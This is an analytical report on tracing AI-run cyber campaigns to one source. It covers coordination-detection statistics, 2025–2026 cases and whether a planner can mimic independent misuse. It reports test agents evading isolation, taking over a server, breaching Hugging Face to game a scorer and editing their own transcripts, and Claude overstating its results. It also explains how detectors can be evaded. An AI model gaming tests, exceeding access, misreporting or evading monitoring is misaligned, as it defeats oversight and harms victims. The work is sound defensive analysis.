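A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 2.0, and a p-value of 0.001 gives 5.9. For independent accounts, the scores should average 0. The table shows the typical average score for pairs of control accounts and for pairs from the operations, and how well the best method recovered the operations' accounts.

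| What the null model keeps when it redraws the times | Control pairs | Operation pairs | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The period in which anyone performed that kind of action | 0.055 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Each account's own active period | 0.021 | 2.57 | 0.40 |
| Each account's dates and usual hours | 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| The times when each item was popular | −0.002 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The null models in the lower rows are better calibrated, because they bring the control pairs closer to the 0 they should have. But they also count much of what the operations did as normal. If fake accounts all work office hours, for example, a null model that keeps each account's usual hours will discount some of their synchrony. The cruder null models leave a lot of ordinary synchrony in the scores, but they recover the operations better.

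An agency would take a risk by adopting a crude null model on this evidence. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the model's advantage comes partly from how researchers collected the data. Each control account had at most 100 posts, all from dates when the operation was active, so the controls' timing differs from the operation's for reasons unrelated to coordination. The data set also includes only operations that Twitter caught, so it may be missing operators who imitated ordinary schedules. The crude null model could lose its advantage against such operators while still raising false alarms.

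The null model based on popularity has a different weakness. Many links and posts in the data had only two users. Redrawing two timestamps from the same two can never produce a gap longer than the real one, so the real gap never looks unusually short. This null model detected no signal in half the cases.

### A dense group is almost always there

Iannucci and colleagues also tested the usual argument that a tightly connected group must be meaningful. They used 199 cases, each pairing an operation with either one kind of action or all kinds pooled. In each case, a program searched for the densest set of accounts, the one with the highest scores between its members relative to its size. They then shuffled the scores among the pairs of accounts 100 times and checked whether the real set was denser than the sets the program found in the shuffled data.

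Depending on the null model, the real set was significantly denser in 181 to 192 of the 199 cases. But in just 84 to 143 cases, it contained more of the operation's accounts than a random set of the same size would. So in many cases the program had found a real group of unusually synchronised accounts that wasn't the operation.

Under the null model that keeps each account's usual hours, the program found a significantly dense set in 105 of the 107 cases where theory predicts that detection is easy (98%), and in 47 of the 51 where theory predicts that it is impossible (92%). The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so finding a dense set barely changes the odds that a detectable operation is present.

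The densest groups may even be the least suspicious, because ordinary users can apparently be more synchronised than people who are paid to coordinate. When Iannucci and colleagues pooled all seven kinds of action and took the group that stood out most, typically only 4% to 22% of its members belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. These groups had average scores 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as the operation's own.

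### How strong the signal has to be

Even a perfect null model would leave some operations undetectable, because a small group can be lost among millions of chance similarities. Iannucci and colleagues calculate where that happens. Suppose k of n accounts coordinate, and call the average score among the group's pairs the signal, μ. All other pairs average 0. Below

μ = √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) or μ = √2 × n/k², whichever is smaller,

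no test is reliable, however much computing power it uses. "Reliable" has a specific meaning here. Below this boundary, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real group add up to at least 0.34 for every possible test.

There are also tests that run quickly. The sum test adds up the scores of all pairs and asks whether the total is too high. The eigenvalue test looks for the weighting of accounts that gives the largest weighted total, which is more sensitive when the high scores are concentrated among a few accounts. At least one of them works from

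μ = √n / (k − 1) or μ = √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)), whichever is smaller.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts coordinate. The formulas for the lower boundary give 0.31 and 1.41, so no test is reliable below about 0.31. The formulas for the quick tests give 1.01 and 1.43, so the eigenvalue test works from about 1.01 upward.

In between, an analyst could in principle examine every possible group of 100 accounts. According to the theory, this would work for signals of about 0.43 or higher, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ groups to check. Nobody has proved whether any test works between 0.31 and 0.43.

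These signals are easier to understand as p-values. Among independent pairs, 5% have a p-value below 0.05. In the model that Iannucci and colleagues use, a signal of 0.31 means that about 10% of the group's pairs have one that low, and a signal of 1.01 means that about 23% do. The group has 4,950 pairs, so even at 1.01 it contributes only about 1,100 pairs with low p-values, compared with roughly 2.5 million that arise by chance in the rest of the population. The test can find the group only because those 1,100 pairs all involve the same 100 accounts.

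The size of the population matters as much as the strength of the signal. If investigators can use registration dates or payment records, for example, to narrow the 10,000 accounts to 1,000 that still include the whole group, the eigenvalue test needs a signal of only 0.32. They shouldn't pick the accounts that look most alike, because the selected accounts would then look coordinated whether or not they were. If the group has only 50 members among 10,000 accounts, the required signal rises to about 2.04.

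### Why combining evidence helps less than it should

Operators often coordinate in several ways at once, such as by sharing the same links and using the same hashtags. In theory, adding up M equally strong and independent kinds of evidence divides every boundary by √M. Four kinds would halve them, so in the example no test would be reliable below about 0.15 and the eigenvalue test would work from about 0.51. A group that can't be detected from its links, hashtags, replies or reposts alone could then be detected from all four together.

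Pooling several kinds of action helped much less with real operations. The calculation assumes that analysts can test every pair of accounts on every kind of action, but the average pair shared items in only 1.34 of the seven kinds. Members of an operation also did different things, so adding a second kind of action often diluted a strong signal with a weak one. Pooling made an operation easy to detect only when at least one kind of action had already made it easy. It usually made the members harder to identify, although that comparison is slightly unfair because the pooled data contained more accounts to search.

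The boundaries also depend on treating the pairs as independent, although two pairs that include the same account aren't. They apply to a single group whose members all coordinate equally strongly, whereas many operations have cells with separate tasks. Calculating them also requires the size of the group, which is rarely known before an investigation. The numbers 0.31 and 1.01 are therefore best used as a rough check on whether an investigation has any chance of succeeding.

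The most damaging assumption is probably that unconnected pairs average 0. The null model that keeps each account's usual hours comes close, with an average of 0.005 for control pairs. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, and an excess of 0.005 on each would put the total about 35 standard deviations above its expected value in the sum test. The test would then report coordination with near certainty among unconnected accounts. The cruder null models leave an excess of 0.021 or 0.055, which could set off the eigenvalue test as well. A sensitive test on a large population therefore mostly detects flaws in the null model, so analysts should run it on known bystanders before trusting its results for suspects.

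### Accounts that have nothing in common

All these methods need accounts that act on the same items, and an operator can avoid that, for example by giving each AI persona its own topics and wording. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how accounts' habits change. The method writes each account's history as a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply, with dots for long pauses. It then cuts the string into short segments and measures how much each differs from what came before. Two accounts can have similar patterns of change without posting the same link.

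Accounts in the same campaign changed in very similar ways, but those ways differed between campaigns. In a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write their posts, the sequence of posts, replies and reposts varied about as much as it did for humans, but the kind of content changed more. Accounts in some other operations differed little from ordinary users, perhaps because real people ran them. Since each campaign has its own pattern, a program that has learned to recognise old campaigns may miss a new one.

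Mostly dormant accounts give an outsider almost no behaviour to compare. Meta found about 575,000 such accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use later, when their age would make them look more trustworthy. The accounts might eventually have gone to one buyer or to hundreds, and an investigator would need the platform's records of who took control of them to learn which.

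## How AI-run campaigns of 2025 and 2026 were traced to one source

Since late 2025, investigators have traced each of several AI-run campaigns to a single source, though in some cases they did not learn who the operator was. The evidence that first made them suspect a common source was usually quite different from the evidence that confirmed it. This difference matters to the minister's agency, which has data on 360 incidents but no access to any attacker's private records.

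### What an AI provider could see

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group the company calls GTG-1002. In September 2025 the group was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. People chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password.

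The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

The victims would have struggled to connect the attacks to one source, because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Anthropic could see the same framework working on several targets at once, with people approving the most serious steps.

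Anthropic hasn't published what tied the accounts to one another or why it attributes them to the Chinese state, so outsiders have to take both claims on trust. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, so different operators may have carried out later thefts from the same victims.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which may not look unusual for a single account.

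Anthropic describes a striking pattern in which variations on one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek also had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, which suggested that someone was spreading one workload across them.

The timing and payments show that someone managed the accounts together, but that someone could have been a reseller. The developers got access through proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

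The request metadata (information sent along with each prompt) was more specific. Anthropic says the metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same actors.

Anthropic released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, which created something like an experiment. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model. This is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems, because ordinary customers also move to new models. Knowing how quickly those customers switched would help, but Anthropic gives no figure.

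None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic competes with all three, and it used its announcement of the accusations to argue for export controls. The attribution may still be correct, but it rests largely on evidence that only Anthropic can check.

### Records from the attackers' own machines

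PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. Four days later, somebody began using AI agents to develop an attack. GreyNoise's *AI-orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* counts at least 440 compromised installations, at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The operator went from an empty workspace to a first real victim in just under four hours. When the full campaign began the next morning, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

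The first clue was the operator's main address, which GreyNoise had been tracking since early July because of attacks on other companies' products. The conclusive evidence was a minute-by-minute record of the machine that directed the agents, including its target lists, its key for an internet-scanning service and a request for the operator's permission to continue. GreyNoise doesn't explain how it obtained this record, though in a report on a later campaign it mentions combining its sensors with "novel sources and methods".

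The list of victims could easily have misled an analyst without the record. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 installations, which GreyNoise thinks more likely reflects who buys PaperCut than a campaign against schools. The break-ins also came a few days after an advisory, as many of the 2021 Exchange attacks had followed a patch, so an analyst could reasonably have guessed that many unconnected attackers were responsible.

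The operator had also drawn up a list of 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia. Such a list can hint at where an operator lives. But the agents broke into 20 installations in eight of those countries, including China and Kazakhstan, and GreyNoise doesn't know why. An analyst could not have worked out the list from which countries had no victims.

In the case that the security company Acronis calls BOSSAI, one server provided both the first clue and the decisive evidence. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that Acronis came across what looked like a misconfigured development machine. It held more than 90,000 files, including logs, chat histories, attack tools and stolen data. Acronis (2026) concluded that one operator had used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. The operator passed work between the agents, which didn't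 communicate with one another.

The known victims had little in common. The agents took case records from Taipei's emergency dispatch system, about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico, and data from three universities in Thailand. Comparing targets probably would not have linked these incidents. AI providers' logs would have helped only partly, because commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused to attack anything. The operator had to use weaker models on rented hardware for the attacks.

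The operator that Snorre Fagerland found by searching for exposed copies of Cairn used AI agents to try to breach more than 1,200 commercial websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents breached more than 100, according to a Reuters report relayed by Mediafax. The operator, who spoke Chinese, typed instructions of fewer than 100 characters and left the rest to the agents. Fagerland estimated that the AI services cost about $5,000, or $50 per breached site.

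Reuters independently identified several victims by analysing the attacker's activity, and some of them confirmed an attack. This check matters because an AI agent can wrongly report that it succeeded. In the GTG-1002 operation, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A recovered transcript is good evidence that one operator attempted a set of attacks, but the victims have to confirm which ones succeeded.

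Investigators have found several other operators through the same kind of carelessness:

- The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes an open server with more than 13,000 files, which showed an operator using AI tools to break into many organisations and rank the most valuable victims.
- Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes an open folder on a controller. It contained about 170,000 web addresses, which the attacker had split into 17 files.
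- Google found more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets on an exposed controller, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*.

Reuters also reviewed logs of a hacker's conversations with the AI agent of Cursor, a programming tool. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that at least one of the companies involved, Bayou Title, appeared on a website where a group called Aur0ra names its victims. The logs link the companies to one another much more firmly than they link the hacker to Aur0ra, since the hacker might have sold the group access to the companies.

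### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, noticed a series of anomalies in its systems. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* argues that each anomaly on its own was only noise, and that the company caught the intrusion by recognising that they were connected. Of these cases, this one comes closest to discovery by statistical pattern, although the company linked events within its own systems rather than attacks on different victims.

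Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). But according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it didn't know which model was responsible, and it alerted the FBI. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that the attacker turned out to be neither a human hacker nor a foreign adversary.

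So the company could tell that software was making the decisions, but not whose software it was. It also seems to have had no way to count the agents. Its later timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, groups about 17,600 recovered actions into roughly 6,280 clusters and attributes them to "an autonomous AI agent", although about 700 agents had taken part.

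They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents exchanging messages through an internal server, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of that server. The staff took the server offline, but the people in charge of incident response didn't realise how significant the messages were. The tests resumed two days later.

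OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, another alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems that at first seemed unconnected to Hugging Face. While investigating this activity, OpenAI's staff found an account on an outside storage service that the agents had been using. The files saved from that account included Hugging Face credentials.

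On 20 July the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials because its attacker had taken them. OpenAI thought this match made it possible that both were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. An unrelated attacker might have found a leaked credential, but was unlikely to have also used that server and that account. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

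Neither company could have made these matches alone. The attribution also depended on luck, because the activity that triggered the decisive alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Hugging Face's view of the motive was close but not quite right. The summary quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test, which the agent thought it could do with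 solutions hosted at Hugging Face.

### Whether 700 agents were one coordinator

Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. They coordinated by assigning each other work and developing rules for sharing equipment. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in the test, because the results would help the others.

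It is less clear that anyone was in charge. One agent, which named itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it was responsible for about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, but only about 5% by 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face grew rapidly and other agents became important organisers. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be between 15% and 49%.

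The agents also behaved alike partly because they ran on only two models and many had the same kind of impossible task. In May, during an unrelated exercise, another OpenAI agent had searched Hugging Face's website for a missing file because it reasoned that the exercise might have come from there. Several isolated agents might therefore have chosen Hugging Face independently. The message board better explains why hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to attack Hugging Face on the same day. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined in.

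By the morning of 12 July, all the main organisers that Wijk and colleagues could identify had stopped running, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The loss of the organisers may have caused the fall, but the fall doesn't show how much the other agents had depended on them, because many ordinary agents had stopped at the same moment and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

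These figures are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The agents had also made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts the team examined, so even a developer's own logs may need checking.

On this evidence, the 700 agents were a loose collective with several leaders. No single agent oversaw the whole operation and chose all the targets and times, and PHASEONE complained of too much duplicated effort. But the agents were one source for the purpose of stopping the attack, because OpenAI could shut them all down. An agency should therefore ask separately who was making the decisions and who could end the attacks. If the same agents had attacked 700 companies, a search for a single planner would have failed, even though one phone call to OpenAI could have stopped them all.

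### First clues and decisive evidence

| Case | Scale | First clue | Decisive evidence | Time to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Sustained suspicious activity on Claude | Anthropic's logs | Ten days to map the operation |
| Distillation | About 24,000 accounts, three developers | Repetitive prompts, with synchronised timing and shared payments for DeepSeek | Request metadata and internet addresses | Not published |
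| PaperCut | 395 identified organisations in 48 countries | An address under watch since early July | Record from the machine directing the agents | Not published |
| BOSSAI | Hundreds of targets in 11 countries | A misconfigured server | Logs and chat histories on that server | Not published |
| Cairn operator | More than 1,200 sites tried, over 100 breached | An exposed installation | The record of the agents' work there | Perhaps a week or two |
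| Hugging Face | About 700 agents, one main victim | Linked anomalies at the victim, then a separate alert at OpenAI | Matching credentials, server name and storage account | Nine days after the first breach, one day after OpenAI's alert |

The estimate for Cairn assumes that Fagerland recognised the operator soon after 2 October, when he began finding exposed installations. The operation had started on 25 September.

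In all six cases, private records showed that the activity came from one source. The records came from an AI provider in two cases, from the attackers' machines in three, and from the victim and the developer together in the Hugging Face case. Something like a statistical pattern supplied the first clue in three cases, but such patterns did not settle any of the six.

A seventh case shows why patterns tend not to be enough to establish a single source. NDTV reports that in October an operation known as CyberStrikeAI checked at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, for weaknesses. Each organisation got a report in the same format, which the security company TrendAI took as a sign of a structured, automated process. That inference seems sound, but two people using the same software could have produced the reports. TrendAI investigated two other AI-assisted cases at the same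 time and didn't establish that the three had a common operator.

The count of six cases settled by private records and none by statistical tests exaggerates the weakness of the tests. A case enters the table only after somebody has confirmed it, and confirmation nearly always requires private records. If a timing test had correctly identified 50 other campaigns, but nobody had found a server or a log to prove it, none of them would appear in the table. Even if the six were a random sample of campaigns, finding none that were settled by patterns would be compatible with patterns settling up to 39% of all campaigns.

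A fairer comparison would group suspicious accounts by timing alone, before anyone knew which ones were linked. Anthropic, for instance, could record those groups and then check them against the request metadata. This would show how often the timing test groups unrelated accounts together or separates accounts that belong together. None of the published reports on these cases includes such a comparison.

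### The operators missing from the table

Most of the attackers in these cases made an avoidable mistake. In a hypothetical group of 100 operators, 20 are careless and 80 are careful. If investigators find half of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones, they will know of about 12 operators, roughly 86% of them careless. Judging by the known cases would then make carelessness seem more than four times as common as it is.

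Provider logs only partly correct this. They can expose an operator whose servers are secure, and they turn up many groups. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists 37 numbered groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, but all 37 came to the attention of one provider. The BOSSAI operator had already moved the attacks themselves to open-weight models. If the operator had also secured the server, neither of the two main kinds of decisive evidence would have been available for those attacks.

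The known cases are also poor guides to tracing a campaign planned by an AI, because most had a person in charge whose instructions or approvals helped to link the attacks. Google wrote in its report for the third quarter of 2026 that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. The Hugging Face agents did act without human direction, but they left tens of thousands of messages on a server, where their developer could read them.

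The absence of a careful planner from the public record is therefore very weak evidence that none exists. If such a planner would escape public identification 95% of the time, this absence is 0.95 times as likely if one exists as if none does, which hardly changes the odds.

Unsolved cases may reveal more about careful operators, although some are unsolved only because nobody has had access to the right server. One unsolved case is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that in about four days the attacker mapped 21 connected systems, cracked 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Many people suspected China, but Taiwan did not confirm which country was responsible.

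Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* places that attack in a "cluster" of seven incidents involving three actors. Tenable says the incidents share weak passwords and badly configured login systems. Those are facts about the victims, so "cluster" here doesn't mean a single campaign.

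## Whether a single coordinator can imitate independent misuse

A planner who secures every server and runs an AI model on private hardware leaves investigators with little evidence beyond the incidents themselves. The planner could then try to make those incidents look like the work of unconnected people. If the imitation were perfect, statistical tests of timing, methods and targets would all fail to reveal the coordination, however many incidents investigators recorded.

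### The argument for perfect imitation

The argument needs three premises:

1. The planner knows what independent misuse looks like.
2. The planner can choose actions with the same probabilities as independent misusers do.
3. The planner loses nothing by doing so.

If the first two premises hold, every possible set of incidents is equally probable under a planner and under independent misuse. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so the evidence never changes anyone's odds that there is a planner. A test that raises an alarm in 5% of quarters when there is no planner also raises one in 5% of quarters when there is, which is no better than chance. The third premise means the planner has no reason to stop imitating.

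A coordinator's attacks add to the total number of incidents. Suppose independent misusers commit an average of ten payroll frauds a week at random times, and a coordinator adds an average of two more, also at random times. The weekly count still follows a Poisson distribution, now with a mean of 12, and the timing of the frauds follows exactly the pattern that 20% more independent misusers would produce.

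The argument covers only the features that the planner imitates. Attacks with perfectly ordinary timing can still share a controller.

### How small the differences have to be

No real imitation would be perfect, so it matters how large a difference the best test could miss. Researchers have worked this out for steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Cachin (1998), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the eavesdropper's task as a test between two hypotheses, an innocent message and one with a hidden part. He measured how well the message was hidden by the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

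D = average of ln(P₀ / P₁) when P₀ is true

For incidents, P₀ is the probability of an observation if the misuse is independent, and P₁ is its probability if a single planner is behind it. D is zero only if P₀ and P₁ are equal for every possible observation.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, applied the same idea to radio. Alice sends Bob a weak signal, and a warden called Willie has to decide whether he is hearing Alice or only noise. Call his chance of a false alarm α and his chance of missing a real signal β. For the best possible test,

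α + β = 1 − V

where V, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to any event. V is awkward to calculate for many observations, but Pinsker's inequality guarantees that it is at most √(D/2). If the observations are independent, their divergences add up to nD, so

α + β ≥ 1 − √(nD/2)

A test that ignores the data has error rates that sum to 1. The detection advantage, meaning the amount by which using the data lowers that sum, is therefore at most √(nD/2).

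Suppose independent misusers' ransom demands follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $50,000, and a coordinator raises the average demand by ε standard deviations to make slightly more money. Then D is ε²/2, and the detection advantage is at most ε√n/2. To keep this bound at 0.1 or less, ε can't exceed 0.2/√n.

| Ransom demands | Largest ε | Increase in each demand | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
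| 100 | 0.02 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | $100 | $1 million |

With a hundred times as many incidents, the coordinator can deviate only ten times as much in total from the pattern of independent misuse. If the coordinator stays within this limit, an agency that accepts a false alarm in 5% of quarters would catch it in at most 15% of quarters.

If the planner keeps the increase at $1,000 for all 10,000 demands, the sum of the error rates is about 0.32 by exact calculation. After 100,000 demands it is about 0.002. Bash and colleagues proved a matching result for radio. Alice can safely send a number of bits proportional to √n. If the number of bits grows faster than that, then as n increases either Bob can't read them reliably or Willie can detect her almost without error, even with a simple detector that measures only the signal's average power.

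Companies have good reason to pool their records. Microsoft warned that ARTEX activity isn't visible in any single company's data, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026). Suppose 100 companies each see 100 of the 10,000 inflated demands. The best test at any one company has a detection advantage of about 0.08, compared with about 0.68 for the best test on the pooled records.

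Recording more features also helps, much as it does for fake accounts. If the planner deviates equally in four independent features, the limit on the deviation in each is halved, to 0.01 for 100 incidents.

### Where the comparison with hidden messages breaks down

The formula adds up the divergence of each incident as if the incidents were independent, but a planner's incidents may not be. In the overlap test, 60 attacks hit 60 different organisations even though some targets were much more popular than others. A planner could arrange this while giving each organisation its ordinary chance of being the target of any single attack. D would then be zero for every incident taken alone, which would suggest that the planner could not be detected, even though independent misusers would avoid all repeats only about 0.03% of the time. The limit holds only if D measures the difference between whole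 sets of incidents.

Willie also has an advantage over the agency, because Bash and colleagues assume he knows exactly how the noise behaves, while the agency has to estimate how strangers behave. To estimate strangers' average ransom demand with a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations, the agency would need about 10,000 demands that it knew came from strangers. If the planner has been active all along, some of the demands the agency attributes to strangers may be the planner's.

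Uncertainty of this kind can loosen the square-root limit. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) cites several papers on sending undetectable messages at a "positive rate", meaning the hidden message can grow in proportion to n. In one, a jammer who doesn't know about the message helps the sender. Unconnected criminals, whose numbers vary unpredictably, might give a planner similar cover without knowing the planner exists.

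In other ways, investigators are better placed than Willie, who only listens. They can close accounts, demand records and set out decoys. *Information theoretic analysis of steganography* (O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger, 1998) modelled hiding as a game against an opponent who acts. A planner facing such an opponent has to make the attacks look independent after a shutdown as well as before it. Independent misusers would recover at different speeds and some would give up, so the planner would have to imitate that too.

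Alice and Bob also need a secret codebook, the only part of their system that Willie doesn't know. If Willie gets a copy, he can look for the message by decoding it as Bob would. A planner's target list and instructions to agents are a kind of codebook. Investigators traced most of the AI-run campaigns of 2025 and 2026 by finding such records.

### Learning and copying what strangers do

The first premise is only partly true. A planner can read public reports of AI misuse, but those reports cover careless operators better than careful ones, and the customers of some companies better than those of others. Still, investigators base their expectations on many of the same reports, and a planner's campaign only has to resemble what they expect.

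A coordinator may not need complete knowledge of independent misuse to imitate it. One of Cachin's schemes for hiding messages, based on data compression, doesn't require knowledge of the statistics of innocent messages. In a later version of *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) notes that secure hiding is possible only if innocent messages satisfy certain conditions, and nobody has shown that crime waves satisfy similar ones.

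Computer security offers some evidence on the second premise. Some intrusion detectors monitor a running program's requests to the operating system and raise an alarm when the sequence looks unusual. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, introduced the mimicry attack, in which an intruder disguises the intrusion as normal behaviour. They defeated one published detector this way and confirmed the result with a worked example on a real implementation.

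The intruder in such an attack has to look normal only in what the detector measures, so later detectors measured more, such as the details of each request as well as the order of requests. Researchers also found that intruders often don't control everything, so the steps that lead up to an exploit can look abnormal even when the exploit itself doesn't. Another response was to randomise part of the detector, so that attackers who knew what normal traffic looked like still couldn't tell exactly what they had to match.

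An agency could record a few features that it never publishes, such as the order in which intruders make their failed attempts. A coordinator can't deliberately imitate independent misusers on a feature without knowing that analysts record it, but might match them by accident if it uses the same software they do.

Such accidents are now quite likely. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA said in a November 2026 alert that attack frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks, not attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 hosts. That isn't a count of attackers, for the same reasons that a count of ARTEX consoles isn't. But it suggests that a planner could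 blend in without inventing thousands of working styles, because many strangers already work in much the same way.

AI tools may also have made some choices of target less suspicious than they used to be. Skilled attackers were once scarce, so if one spent days studying an obscure charity's website, somebody probably wanted that charity in particular. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that cheap computing power removes this limit, so agents can examine anybody's forgotten subdomains and old code. If he is right, close attention to an unlikely victim is much weaker evidence of a plan than it was a few years ago.

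Innocent explanations for bursts are also becoming more common. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no patch yet) in August 2026, against an average of 8 a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). If these appear at random times, the chance that at least one appeared in the two days before a given burst has risen from about 41% to about 76%. A planner's burst will therefore usually follow an exploit that could plausibly explain it, even if the two are unrelated.

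### What imitation costs

The third premise is the weakest. Much of a single planner's advantage over a crowd of strangers comes from coordination, which the planner has to give up to imitate them. In the example of 60 attacks with some popular targets, seven or eight attacks would have to hit earlier targets again for the number of repeats to be realistic. The planner also couldn't pass on the payroll trick that one intruder discovered on the 14th attempt, because each new intruder would have to fail about as often as a stranger would.

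Independent attackers also sometimes interfere with each other. Google found an exposed attack server that held scripts for removing other attackers' webshells (small programs that give an intruder control of a web server). A coordinator imitating independent attackers perfectly would occasionally have to make its agents remove each other's access to compromised servers.

Imitating independent misusers takes the most extra effort when a plan needs particular targets. Suppose a planner wants to break into eight specific companies out of 1,000 that are equally attractive to independent misusers. Attacking them directly takes eight successful attacks. Choosing victims at random, as independent misusers in effect do, would take about 2,500 attacks for an even chance of hitting all eight.

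The planner could instead attack the eight companies directly and hide those attacks among 352 attacks on random companies. If investigators already had a list of the eight, they would expect about three of the 360 incidents to involve those companies by chance, and eight or more only about 1% of the time. A test that raised an alarm at eight would then catch this planner every time. Investigators without the list could not run that test, which is another reason to list dangerous combinations of targets before any attacks happen.

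A coordinator also has trouble imitating independent misusers when its plan depends on timing. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the attacks on three continents' power grids have to happen at once, so their timing can't look random. But the break-ins that prepare for them could be spread over months and look like any others. A timing test might then detect the coordination only after the power had failed.

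Unused access may give an earlier warning. Thieves usually want to steal something, demand money or sell their access fairly soon, whereas someone preparing for a future date has to leave the intrusion idle. Many idle intrusions would therefore be odd. They would not prove coordination, because people who sell access also leave dormant software behind, as some of the Ivanti attackers apparently did. But they would be a reason to search similar organisations for the same software before anybody uses it.

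A planner who wants only general disorder avoids most of these difficulties. If any hospital or bank will do, the planner can choose targets as randomly as a crowd would and still get what they want. The same is roughly true of a planner who wants money, except that the money has to reach them eventually, and choosing targets at random doesn't hide the payment trail.

Whether a single coordinator can imitate independent misuse depends on its plan. I expect that a coordinator seeking widespread disruption could match the timing and targets of many independent misusers for a long time. One that needs to target eight particular companies could probably imitate them only while nobody suspects which eight.

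### Noisy tools and hidden operators

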